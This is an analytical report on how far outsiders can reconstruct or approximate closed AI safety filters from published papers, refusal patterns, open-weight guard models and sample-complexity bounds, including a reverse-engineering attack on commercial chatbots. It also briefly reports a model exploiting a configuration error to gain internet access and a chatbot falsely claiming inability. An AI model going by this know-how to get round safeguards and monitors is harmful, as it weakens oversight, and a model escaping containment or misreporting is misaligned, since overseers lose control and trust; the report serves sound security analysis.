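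EconoTimes' account is most specific about how OpenAI contains its research models. For example, OpenAI can stop such a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. These details help readers judge how carefully OpenAI handles its own models, but they are little use to someone trying to copy the filter that customers face. Anthropic's two papers, by contrast, describe the method for one filter in detail but include little about the company's internal procedures.

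EconoTimes reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. "Critical" means that a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. The ratings again mainly show outsiders where to expect the strictest checks.

Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the first tier of one system is a fast classifier that determines whether content is "related to biology". A second check, which uses more compute, runs only when necessary. An outsider can imitate much of the first tier because most people would agree on what counts as biology. It is much harder to guess how the second check decides which biology is dangerous.

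### Monitoring after the conversation

Anthropic has also published some details of its monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after it replies. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so the share of actual misuse that the check catches could be higher or lower.

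The paper's version of the instruction to Claude is only "for illustration", so the real wording remains private. An outsider could write a similar instruction for another model, but the ratings would probably differ because the quality of the assessment depends on the model.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool in public beta for business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't retain. The tool flags misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. A replica that classifies one message at a time can't reproduce this monitoring, even with the right rules.

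### Disclosed and missing details by layer

The table of Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures leaves out the removal of dangerous material from a model's initial training data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of frontier developers by a research group on AI governance, includes this practice. It is hard to detect from outside because, when a model gives a vague answer, a user can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

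| Layer | Disclosed | Missing | Can an outsider guess the missing part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Intended behaviour; some refusal rates, such as OpenAI's 91.5% | Training examples; which test requests got through | The general pattern, yes; accidental gaps in one version, no |
| Text classifier (Anthropic) | Training method, base model, experimental rules, share of traffic refused | Production rules, examples, weights, thresholds | Main rules, largely; strictness, roughly; individual mistakes, no |
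| Activation probe (Anthropic) | Formula; its share of the final score | Learned weights; the main model's activations | No |
| Topic filter (OpenAI) | The first tier detects biology | Rules and thresholds of the second check | The first tier, mostly; the second, only in clear cases |
| Limits by account (OpenAI) | Higher-risk accounts get more refusals | What makes an account higher risk | Poorly |
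| Review after the conversation | Contents of Claude's self-assessment and its detection rate; types of tool that OpenAI uses | The real instruction; which ratings lead to action | The instruction, roughly; the consequences, no |
| Enforcement (OpenAI) | Severity, repeat behaviour and legal obligations count | How much each factor counts | Only in extreme cases |

### Why published rules leave borderline cases open

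Published rules exclude many possible filters. Anthropic's two example lists show that the filter should allow chemistry homework and block advice on producing a chemical weapon, and almost any competent copy will get both right. These cases are little use to an attacker, who is looking for harmful requests that the filter mistakenly allows.

The rules aren't worded precisely enough to settle borderline cases. "Explaining high-school chemistry" is on the allowed list and "purifying restricted chemicals" is on the forbidden one. A general question about how distillation works clearly belongs to the first. If the user then asks about a particular industrial solvent, two careful readers could classify the question differently, and so could two filters.

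The filter also learns the rules mainly through examples. If the model that wrote the examples produced many questions about solvents and few about pesticides, the filter's decisions on pesticides depend more on its base model and chance. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of varying the examples generally improved detection at a fixed rate of false alarms. An outsider with the same rules but a smaller model and less data would therefore get a different filter.

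The rules also don't determine how strict a safeguard is. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the same weapons domain, the false alarm rate was about 1.74%. Part of the improvement came from a longer list of allowed subjects, which a reader of the rules could see. The team also changed the thresholds and training data, but a reader couldn't tell from the rules which requests those changes affected.

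Cunningham and colleagues trained three Anthropic filters, the probe and two text classifiers, on examples from the same source and set each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The filters still differed in how many attacks they stopped, and the probe's errors were partly independent of the classifiers'. An outsider working from documents has neither the production rules nor the examples, so a copy should differ from the original at least as much. To find out where it differs, the outsider needs to see decisions the real filter has made.

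## What refusals reveal, and how close a copy gets

Each decision that an outsider sees narrows down what the filter could be, but usually not by much. If the only visible outcomes are "allowed" and "refused", one decision carries on average at most one bit of information, the amount that settles a question with two equally likely answers. It carries less if the observer could have guessed the outcome. If p is the probability of a refusal, the average information in bits is

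I(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

For a coin toss, p = 0.5 and I = 1 bit. Anthropic's probe-and-classifier design refused 0.05% of production traffic, so for a typical request p = 0.0005 and I is about 0.006 bits. An observer would have to watch roughly 160 ordinary requests to learn as much as from one request with a 50% chance of refusal. A refusal provides about 11 bits, but only one in 2,000 requests is refused.

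### Scores, categories and notices

A filter reveals much more if it returns a number. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which documents the filters on its Gemini models, describes two scores for each of four kinds of harm: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. One score measures how likely the text is to be harmful, and the other measures how severe the harm would be. Google says the scores run from 0 to 1, rounded to one decimal place, although the sample replies on the same page show many more decimal places. With 11 possible values each, the eight scores could carry up to about 28 bits. They probably carry far less because they overlap, but an observer still learns how far a text was from the threshold. Google doesn't update these filters for a model version it has already released, so old records stay valid for that version.

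The scores from Gemini's configurable safety filters are of limited use to attackers. Customers can switch these filters off, and they have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they are off, the API returns no scores. The filters that customers can't configure, such as the one for child sexual abuse material, return only a code. A copy of the filters would mainly help against another company's product that runs on Gemini with the filters on, and that company may not pass the scores on to its users.

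A stated reason reveals more than a bare refusal but less than a numerical score. If a filter names one of four equally likely categories, each refusal carries two more bits of information than one that names no category. Anthropic's API names the category. OpenAI's notices have become vaguer, judging by an OpenAI help page that covers GPT-5.6. The older notices said that a user's conversations had multiple flags for possible cybersecurity or biological risk, which revealed both the subject and that flags add up. The newer ones mention additional safety checks, or just say that the content can't be shown.

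Some refusals are triggered by earlier activity and have little to do with the current request. When suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke an account's access to some models, and requests then return an error code for OpenAI's cyber policy. If a business customer hasn't given its users separate identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access. On Anthropic's API, a conversation that continues after a filter refusal will keep producing refusals until the programmer removes or rewords the message that caused the first one. Ten refusals in a row may therefore result from a single decision, in which case a builder who treats them as ten separate examples will train the copy on nine wrongly labelled requests.

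### What the wording gives away

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the 3,200 replies. The models complied at least partly with 21% of the requests and wrote refusals to 77%. The other 2% returned an error message showing that a separate filter had intervened.

The models rarely cited a rule when explaining a refusal. Of the refusals expressed in words, 70% were on ethical or legal grounds, 23% had no stated reason, 6% were attributed to the developer's policy and 1% to inability. Ethical reasons mostly repeat what is obvious from the request. For example, being told that a weapon could hurt people doesn't help an outsider work out which questions about weapons the model would have answered.

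The wording of a refusal is much better evidence of which model is answering. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. If the two models are considered equally likely sources before the wording is read, a refusal without a reason is at least 11 times as likely to have come from GPT-4o as from Opus 4.6. Wording can also indicate a model's age. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer. These patterns held when Li and colleagues collected replies again with a partly different set of requests. An outsider could use them to guess which model runs inside another company's product, and then look up what the model's developer has published.

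A model's stated reason for refusing may also be wrong. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a chatbot that readily assessed outside companies but replied that the function was not available when the subject was its own provider. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single 86-turn conversation, but it suggests that a builder should record the model's behavior separately from its explanation.

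### Telling the filter from the model

An outsider who wants to copy a filter needs to know which refusals came from it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put one text filter in front of two open-weight models and counted the filter's blocks separately from the models' own refusals. The filter's share of all refusals was 0%, 41–45% or 99%, depending on what text it received. In the 41–45% setting, the filter blocked 28 to 30 of 100 harmful requests, and the models refused another 34 to 44. The 99% setting can't occur in a real product, because it gave the filter information that only the tester had.

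Refusal totals can almost completely hide whether the filter or the model refused. In another of their comparisons, a system with one filter refused 100 of 100 harmful requests, and the filter was responsible for 99 of those refusals. The same model with a different filter refused 91, none of them because of the filter. Anyone who tried to copy the second filter by training on those 91 refusals would have copied the model's refusal behavior instead.

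Outsiders can often tell the two layers apart, even when the developer, unlike Anthropic, doesn't label them. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) used the format, wording and timing of replies to distinguish filter blocks from model refusals, with an average F1 score of 98%. F1 combines the share of suspected blocks that were real with the share of real blocks that the method found. The method also identified the broad kinds of content each filter covered.

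Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary by the AI security company involved in the research, reports tests on 162 combinations of nine filters, six styles of blocking and three language models. Forty prompts were enough to detect whether a filter was present in every case, with no false alarms on systems without one. Wording and response format were the most reliable signals. Timing was weaker, since a model without a filter may also answer a malicious prompt briefly. A language model that judged the replies by their text alone did worse, detecting filters with 86% accuracy and wrongly reporting a filter in 33% of the tests without one.

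These results are strong, but knowing that a filter covers jailbreaks or toxic language is far from enough to predict its decisions. An attacker gains the most if the filter turns out to be public, because they can then download the original instead of building a copy. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2026) presents a test that identifies which of four open-source guard models a system uses, with perfect accuracy in several scenarios.

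### Requests near the edge

Even the model itself predicts its refusals poorly when requests are borderline. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and two paraphrases of each, then gave each model the same text in a fresh conversation. The accuracy of the predictions ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

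Accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 78.8% on requests that a model refused inconsistently (20–40% or 60–80% of the time). Someone who knew the more common outcome for each request and always guessed it would be right 60–80% of the time, so the models' predictions were of little or no extra use. The exact accuracy figures are uncertain because there were only 18 to 75 such requests per model.

An outsider could ask a model about its refusals instead of provoking them. The answers would be good for clear cases, but the published rules mostly settle those already. A model also has no obvious way to predict what a separate filter will do.

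This inconsistency also limits how accurate any copy can be. GPT-5.2 was consistent across paraphrases only 75% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for the two Claude models. A very good copy could reproduce the variation that comes from wording, but not the variation that comes from chance. If a model randomly refuses a request 70% of the time, no copy can predict its decisions on that request with more than 70% accuracy.

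Results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals, the accuracy of the Claude and GPT predictions changed by 15 to 32 percentage points, because these models often decline one part of a request and help with another. Two builders who label partial refusals differently could train noticeably different copies from the same replies.

### How many decisions a copy needs

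Learning theory gives a rough idea of how many decisions a builder has to collect. Suppose that what the builder already knows leaves a finite set of candidate rules, each of which either allows or refuses every possible input, and that the original's rule is among them. The builder collects some inputs with the original's decision on each, then picks any candidate that matches all of them. A standard bound gives a sufficient number of examples:

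m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

- m is the number of inputs with known decisions.
- H is the set of candidate rules, |H| is how many it contains, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- e is the highest error rate the builder will accept, meaning the share of inputs on which the chosen rule and the original disagree.
- d is the accepted risk of ending up with a rule whose error rate is above e.

A rule with an error rate above e matches the original on one random input with a probability below 1 − e. It matches on all m independent inputs with a probability below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−e·m). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them matches on all m inputs is at most |H| · exp(−e·m). Requiring this to be at most d and solving for m gives the bound.

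If e = 0.05 and d = 0.01, the builder wants 99% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 5%. A set of 1,000 separate yes-or-no design choices produces 2^1000 candidates. In that case ln|H| is about 693.1 and ln(1/d) is about 4.6, so the bound is about 13,960 examples. If documents have already cut the candidates to 2^100, the bound falls to about 1,480. Each halving of the candidates saves about 14 examples, whether it comes from a system card, a research paper or a correct guess. Raising the confidence to 99.99%, by reducing d to 0.0001, adds only 92 examples.

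Nobody can count the candidates for a real filter, so these figures can't tell us how many examples it would take to copy a particular product. They do show why published rules and recorded decisions are more useful together. Li and colleagues released their data, which gives an outsider 200 requests per model without querying the models. At the same e and d, 200 examples are enough to choose among only about 220 candidates, so documents would first have to rule out nearly all the others. The data are much less useful for copying the separate filters, which blocked only 2% of the 3,200 requests, or about 64 across 16 models.

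The most important assumption is that the copy will be used on inputs like those it was trained on. Formally, both sets of inputs must be independent draws from the same source. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption by training a copy on ordinary conversations and then searching for strange inputs that it fails to catch. There is no guarantee that the original will treat those inputs the same way, because the 5% of cases where the two disagree could include every input the search finds.

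The original's rule also has to be among the candidates. An outdated or misread document can lead the builder to exclude the right rule, and the bound then no longer applies. The right rule can also be missing if the original uses account history and the copy doesn't. The recorded decisions have to be correct as well, which they aren't if they mix the filter's blocks with the model's refusals. If no candidate fits perfectly, the builder has to settle for the best match and needs more examples. A related bound, m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/d)) / (2e²), gives about 140,000 examples for 2^1000 candidates just to estimate every candidate's error rate to within five percentage points.

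The bound gives a number of answers that is enough, but a builder who chooses each input based on earlier answers may need far fewer. Still, because each yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, singling out one of 2^1000 equally likely rules takes at least 1,000 answers on average. The bound also doesn't account for computing time, so a matching rule may exist that no practical method would find.

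### Fidelity, and why a high figure can mean little

Fidelity is the fraction of inputs in a stated set on which a copy makes the same decision as the original. The choice of inputs matters as much as the result, especially when refusals are rare.

Consider a filter that blocks 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. A "copy" that never refuses anything agrees with it on the other 999,500, so its fidelity is 99.95%. Two other hypothetical copies reach the same figure:

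| Copy | Original's 500 blocks reproduced | Blocks missed | Extra blocks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses | 0 | 500 | 0 | 99.95% |
| Refuses 500 requests, half of them the right ones | 250 | 250 | 250 | 99.95% |
| Refuses all the right ones and 500 others | 500 | 0 | 500 | 99.95% |

A useful report therefore gives agreement separately for requests that the original blocks and requests that it allows. The first copy would score 0% on the blocked requests and 100% on the allowed ones, which shows that it blocks nothing.

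Rare refusals also make the learning bound less useful. The filter would block only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, or about seven in 13,960. A copy that never refuses would therefore have an error rate of 0.05%, so an error rate of 5% doesn't show that a copy has learned when to refuse. Reducing the error rate to a tenth of the block rate requires setting e = 0.00005, which raises the bound for 2^1000 candidates to about 14 million examples. Builders can avoid needing so many by collecting more borderline and harmful requests, but the guarantee then applies to that mixture instead of ordinary traffic.

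A copy can agree with the original on most harmful requests and still not show an attacker the original's weaknesses. Suppose each blocks 95 of 100 harmful requests, but the five that the copy allows are different from the five that the original allows. They disagree on ten requests, so fidelity is 90%, yet the original has none of the five weaknesses an attacker would find by studying the copy. The relevant figure for an attacker is how many of the harmful requests allowed by the copy also get past the original.

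### A copy of three commercial chatbots

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, tried to copy the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They queried the live systems and used the results to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They report, as their main result, that the copies reached a rule matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees. That figure excludes the cost of computing, for which the team had four professional graphics cards.

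The 0.92 comes from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. The copies mostly chose the same options as the originals, with F1 scores on one dataset from about 0.93 for DeepSeek to 0.95 for ChatGPT. This doesn't show how closely the copies reproduce the originals' safeguards, because two chatbots can agree on ethical questions and still refuse different requests. The paper also gives no score for Llama before training. Many chatbots would probably choose similar answers, so it's unclear how much of the agreement came from copying.

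The measurements of actual replies are weaker. The team had other models rate how harmful the replies were, with lower scores for safer ones. One set of test prompts consisted of jailbreaks and the other of prompt injections, which try to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its own. These are the scores from Llama Guard, an open-weight guard model:

| System | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: copy | Injections: original | Injections: copy |
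|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT. The ratio was more than 20 when a second guard model, ShieldGemma, did the scoring. The copies were closer to the originals on injections, where GPT-4o, the third judge, rated the copy of ChatGPT as safer than the original (0.470 compared with 0.528). The new method also beat the older extraction methods in most of the comparisons, so the copies learned something from the systems they queried. But these figures are all averages, and they don't measure how faithfully the copies reproduce the originals.

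The paper includes a measure of how far a copy has progressed from its untrained state (the base) towards the original, and the formula appears to be upside down. As printed, it is

progress = (original's score − base score) / (copy's score − base score).

If the base scores 0.30 and the original 0.10, a copy at 0.20 is halfway there, but the printed formula gives 2. Under that formula, progress would start near infinity and fall to 1 as the copy improved. Reported progress instead rises from 0.73 to 1.0 for ChatGPT on injections, which fits the inverted fraction, so the error is most likely only in the printed formula. Even so, either version equals exactly 1 only if the copy and the original have the same score, and the final scores from the same judge were 0.470 and 0.528. The two results may come from different stages of training, or the team may have capped the measure at 1.

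In another set of results, the copies told harmful prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy. This accuracy appears to be measured against the datasets' own labels, so it shows how well a copy works as a filter, but not how often it agrees with the system it imitates. On jailbreaks, the copy of DeepSeek missed 26.5% of the harmful prompts, but the paper doesn't show whether DeepSeek missed the same ones.

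Yao and colleagues also didn't separate the filter from the model. They describe the target as a filter that corrects a model's output, but they could see only the final replies, and some or all of the refusals may have come from the models' own training. The result is better described as a partial imitation of each chatbot's cautious behaviour. Because the team queried live systems, it is evidence about what can be extracted from a chatbot's replies rather than learned from published documents.

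The paper's section on "transferability" reports the accuracy of copies trained on jailbreaks and tested on injections, or the reverse, which was between 80% and 87%. The section could easily mislead someone interested in attacks, because the team did not test whether an input that gets past a copy also gets past ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen3.

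## Open-weight models used in place of a closed safeguard

An outsider can study a closed filter by using an open-weight analogue, a stand-in that resembles it, instead of training a copy. Several companies publish guard models with downloadable weights that can serve this purpose. This takes no queries to the original and gives white-box access to the stand-in. The hard part is finding out whether the stand-in makes the same mistakes as the original.

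### What the open guards take in and put out

Other open-weight safeguards followed the example of Meta's Llama Guard. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the first version as a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that checks prompts and answers against a list of harms. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it labels content safe or unsafe and lists the categories that unsafe content violates. Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard do similar work on text.

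Some newer guards take the rules as an input too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy that the user has written, then judges a text under it. Mistral, a French AI company, released Shieldstral in August 2026. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the user asks a yes-or-no question about some content, such as whether it promotes physical violence, and the model returns a score:

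s = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)),

where a and b are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". If a = 2 and b = 1, then s is about 0.73, and the user decides whether that is high enough to block.

| Guard | Parameters | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | Prompts and answers, text or images | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Up to 27 billion | Prompts and answers | Judgement against preset categories |
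| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Prompts and answers; one version checks answers as they appear | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, October 2025) | 20 or 120 billion | A written policy and the content | A decision and the reasoning behind it |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA, June 2026) | 4 billion | A prompt, an optional image and the answer | Safe or unsafe for each, with categories and optional reasoning |
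| HaloGuard 1.0 (Astroware AI, July 2026) | 0.8 or 4 billion | Prompts only | Verdict, category and confidence |
| Shieldstral (Mistral, August 2026) | 3 billion | A policy question and text or an image | A score from 0 to 1 |

Releasing an open guard model doesn't show that a company relies on it. Meta may or may not filter its own assistant with Llama Guard, and the same goes for Google and ShieldGemma. Mistral keeps Shieldstral separate from its hosted services, at least as a product. *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says users should run the model themselves because Mistral has no endpoint for it. Mistral's hosted moderation service uses a different design, a classifier with nine categories that Mistral defines. OpenAI has been much more explicit about how its open guard relates to its own safeguards.

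### OpenAI's open model and its internal tool

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the open models "an open-weight implementation of an approach we developed internally". OpenAI trained the internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on whether content broke a policy. Because the policy is an input, staff can revise it without retraining the tool. OpenAI often starts a new model with strict policies and loosens them as it learns more about the risks.

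In production, small classifiers first identify content about biology and self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then checks. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total compute.

gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, therefore share a method. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning its open-weight general models, gpt-oss, but doesn't state what Safety Reasoner is built on, how large it is, or how much training data the two have in common. Outsiders also lack OpenAI's production policies, so they have to guess at the rules they give gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's written reasoning won't supply the missing policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect OpenAI's policies.

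OpenAI scored both on the same three tests. In the internal test, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and OpenAI counted the answer as correct only if every judgement was correct. The other two tests use public data and F1 scores.

| Model | Internal test, accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
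| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

These numbers measure how often each model was right, not how often two models agreed, so they don't show that the open models are good replicas. On the internal test, Safety Reasoner was right on 52.2% of the texts and the larger open model on 46.3%. Because these add up to less than 100%, the two might never have been right on the same text. The open model could also have been right only where Safety Reasoner was. The actual overlap is presumably nearer the second case, but OpenAI hasn't published it. The smaller open model's accuracy was also much closer to that of gpt-5-thinking, a general model, than to Safety Reasoner's.

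The comparison is also more than a year old. Since then, OpenAI has added classifiers that use the guarded model's activations, which gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't receive.

### What makes two guards alike

Two guards are more likely to share mistakes if their developers started from the same base model, because fine-tuning may leave some of the base's weaknesses in place. Open guards use a small number of base models. NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety from Google's Gemma 3 4B, and it fine-tuned an earlier guard from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to *TRACE* (2026), Alibaba built both Qwen3Guard and the newer YuFeng-XGuard on its Qwen3 models. Anthropic fine-tunes its filters from Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't download, so open guards don't share a base model with those filters.

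An open-weight substitute can perform differently from a closed safeguard even when both are built on the same base model. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 2 9B with a short prompt and a few examples blocked attacks better than ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same model.

Guards also resemble each other because their developers use similar lists of harms. Llama Guard 2, for instance, follows a list aligned with the safety guidelines of MLCommons, an industry consortium. But developers can agree that hate speech belongs on the list and still disagree about a particular joke. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the small American company Astroware AI, reports a review of 1,420 cases in which the guard's verdict differed from a benchmark's label. Judged by HaloGuard's own rules, the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. The benchmark labelled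 one disputed prompt, a request for a joke about men, as harmful, but HaloGuard's rules allow it. Because the company was reviewing its own guard, the figure is better evidence of disagreement between rulebooks than of errors in the benchmark.

Guards can also share training data. *Opir* (2026) traces several to WildGuardMix, a public collection of 92,000 labelled examples. WildGuard was trained directly on it, PolyGuard's developers built a larger multilingual dataset on it, and AprielGuard's developers included it in a training mixture.

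Synthetic data could have a similar effect if developers generate it with the same models. Astroware used other companies' language models to translate its examples into 46 languages, and these models typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in each language. Astroware partly blames these refusals for HaloGuard's poor results in some languages. In one set of tests, the smaller version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian and Nepali languages, compared with 16.2% in a mostly European group. Another developer who used the same models for translation might get the same gap, although nobody seems to have tested this.

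HaloGuard is also the closest to an open version of Anthropic's published method. Astroware wrote a constitution with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, and generated about 1.26 million examples from it. For every harmful subcategory, it created harmless counterparts with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary, so that the guard would learn to recognise intent instead of alarming words. Training the smaller version took only eight hours on two professional graphics cards, not counting the work of producing the data.

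HaloGuard is still not a replica of Anthropic's filter. It covers many more subjects than Anthropic's weapons rules, and it checks only prompts, so it can't imitate an output filter. Astroware compared it with other open guards, and the smaller version had the highest average F1 score, 90.9. Astroware did not compare it with Anthropic's decisions, so HaloGuard may be a better filter than most and still be a poor guide to what Anthropic blocks.

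### What sets a closed safeguard apart

Private data is probably the most important difference that an outsider can't remove. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from a policy alone. A developer with a large service can also keep adding examples from attacks it has caught. If those examples close a gap in the production filter, the gap remains in the open analogue, and an attacker who finds it there can't use it against the production filter.

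A guard model's size and design also matter, as Anthropic found for size with its own classifiers. Most open guards learn to produce a verdict directly, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) argues that this encourages them to rely on a narrow set of telltale features. The paper's guard, LLaDA-Guard, instead estimates how well a text fits each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe". *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a much smaller guard that identifies harmful content, jailbreak strategies and refusals in a single pass, but it is still too sensitive to harmless trigger words. A weakness caused by one of these designs may not exist in a filter that uses another.

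An open guard that reads only text can't stand in for a probe on the guarded model's activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes such probes as a practical part of safeguards already in use.

The open guards differ widely from one another. In Astroware's comparison, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 97.2 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, while ShieldGemma scored 57.3. On ToxicChat, which comes from real chatbot conversations, ShieldGemma scored 72.9 and Llama Guard 4 scored 51.3. Someone who used one as a stand-in for the other would badly misjudge its performance on these tests, and there's little reason to expect a closer match with a filter whose design is secret.

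### Approximating a model with part of itself

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tested whether part of a model is enough to predict the full model's refusals. The models had no separate filter to extract, so the researchers built candidate classifiers from parts of five open-weight models and compared each candidate's decisions with the full model's on two datasets. The best candidates agreed with the full model at an F1 score above 80%, using as little as 20% of the network.

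The F1 score here depends on precision, P (the share of the candidate's refusals that the full model also refused), and recall, R (the share of the full model's refusals that the candidate reproduced):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the full model refuses 100 of 200 requests, and the candidate also refuses 100, including 80 of the same ones. Precision and recall are then both 0.8 and F1 is 80%, although the two models disagree on 40 requests. A candidate that refused all 200 would have precision 0.5, recall 1 and F1 67%. A score just above 80% on an evenly divided set is therefore clearly better than blanket refusal but well short of a perfect match.

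The 20% figure also applies to the easier case, in which the inputs had not been manipulated to get past the model's refusals. With manipulated inputs, candidates made from less than half of the network represented the model's decisions poorly. Attackers care about manipulated inputs, so a usable stand-in needs considerably more than 20% of the model.

Later work on the internals of open models suggests why part of a model can do so well and where it might fail. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. Each kind corresponded to its own direction in the model's activations. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Many kinds of refusal shared a core of internal features, but there were also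 features specific to a subject or style. A small part of the network might capture the core and miss the rest, in which case agreement measured on one kind of harmful request wouldn't necessarily hold for another.

Both teams needed the weights, and an outsider can't extract a fifth of Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra. These results are therefore little evidence about closed models unless a closely related model is open. That could happen if a company fine-tuned its private guard from a public base model, or published a smaller model trained on the same data. Even then, the outsider would be studying the related model, and agreement between a model and part of itself doesn't show how well two related models agree.

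### Whether developers should release close relatives

Open guards protect people who can't build their own. A small company that runs an open-weight chatbot has no filter unless it adds one, and Shieldstral, an open guard, fits on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The company can adapt the guard to its own rules and keep its users' conversations on its own machines. OpenAI developed another open guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, with ROOST, a group that works on open safety tools. ROOST's technology chief, Vinay Rao, argues that organisations deserve to study and modify critical safety technology freely.

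NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation and others made a broader case for open tools in July 2026, when they launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that open tools make controls such as guardrails easier for many defenders to inspect, test and improve. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) likewise promises defenders more visibility and control. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this view because it sells chips used to run such models. These general arguments also don't settle whether a company should publish a filter related to the one that guards its own most capable model.

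In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, recommend keeping production filters strictly separate from publicly available models. They also warn against exposing "close siblings" of a safeguard, whether as open weights or through a moderation service. They suggest that a production filter will be safer if the developer trains it on private data or starts from an unreleased base model.

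The best argument for this advice is that the developer can't withdraw the weights after release, even if they turn out to reveal too much, so attackers can keep practising on the relative. FAR.AI's team has some evidence that such practice helps, since attacks it prepared on one set of open models worked on a different set for 33% of harmful requests. A close relative should be at least as useful to attackers as an unrelated stand-in. Small companies could still protect themselves with a guard unrelated to any production system.

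OpenAI's practice seems to be in tension with the advice. It has published gpt-oss-safeguard, and it says its first-stage classifiers for biology and self-harm are like the models behind its public Moderation API. Whether either counts as a close sibling depends on shared weights and data, and OpenAI has published little about those.

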